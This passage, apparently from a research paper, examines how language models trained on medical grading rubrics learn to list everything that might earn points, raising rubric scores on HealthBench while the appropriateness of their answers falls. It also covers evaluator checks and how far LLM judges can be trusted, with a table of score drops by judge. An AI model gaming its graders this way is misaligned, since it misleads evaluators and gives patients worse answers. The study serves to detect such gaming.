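The models' appropriateness fell on HealthBench even though they had trained on other rubrics. Keeping a benchmark's questions and criteria out of the training data is therefore not enough to protect its scores. A model that has learned to mention everything that might earn points on a typical medical rubric will gain points on any rubric of that kind. Before comparing HealthBench scores, an evaluator would need to know whether the developers had trained their models on similar rubrics.

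These results give much less reason to distrust the scores of models that were never trained on a rubric. Developers can still optimize for a rubric somewhat by choosing the version of a model that scores highest on it, but this is weaker optimization than hundreds of training steps. The medical model that imitated the best of six answers suggests that such selection can be harmless.

Evaluators can run some of the same checks without training anything. They can delete the required content from a sample of answers and see whether the answers lose the points, or add irrelevant items and see whether the score rises. They can also ask judges to compare answers without the rubric. Penalizing length is a weaker safeguard, since halving the maximum length in training left appropriateness almost as low as before.

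All of these findings rest on the verdicts of language models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main judge of appropriateness, agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with each other on HealthBench (a balanced F1 of 0.62 compared with 0.65), and clearly less on criteria about the complexity of responses (0.45 compared with 0.57). Two other models also marked the answers before and after training on the weighted sum:

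| Judge | Untrained | Trained | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 19.3 |

The answers got worse by all three judges' scores, but the largest fall was more than three times the smallest. The smallest came from Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same model family as the judge used in training and may miss the same faults. Physicians had marked other models' answers to test the judges, but they did not mark the trained models' answers in either Mahmoud and colleagues' study or the ProRubric study.
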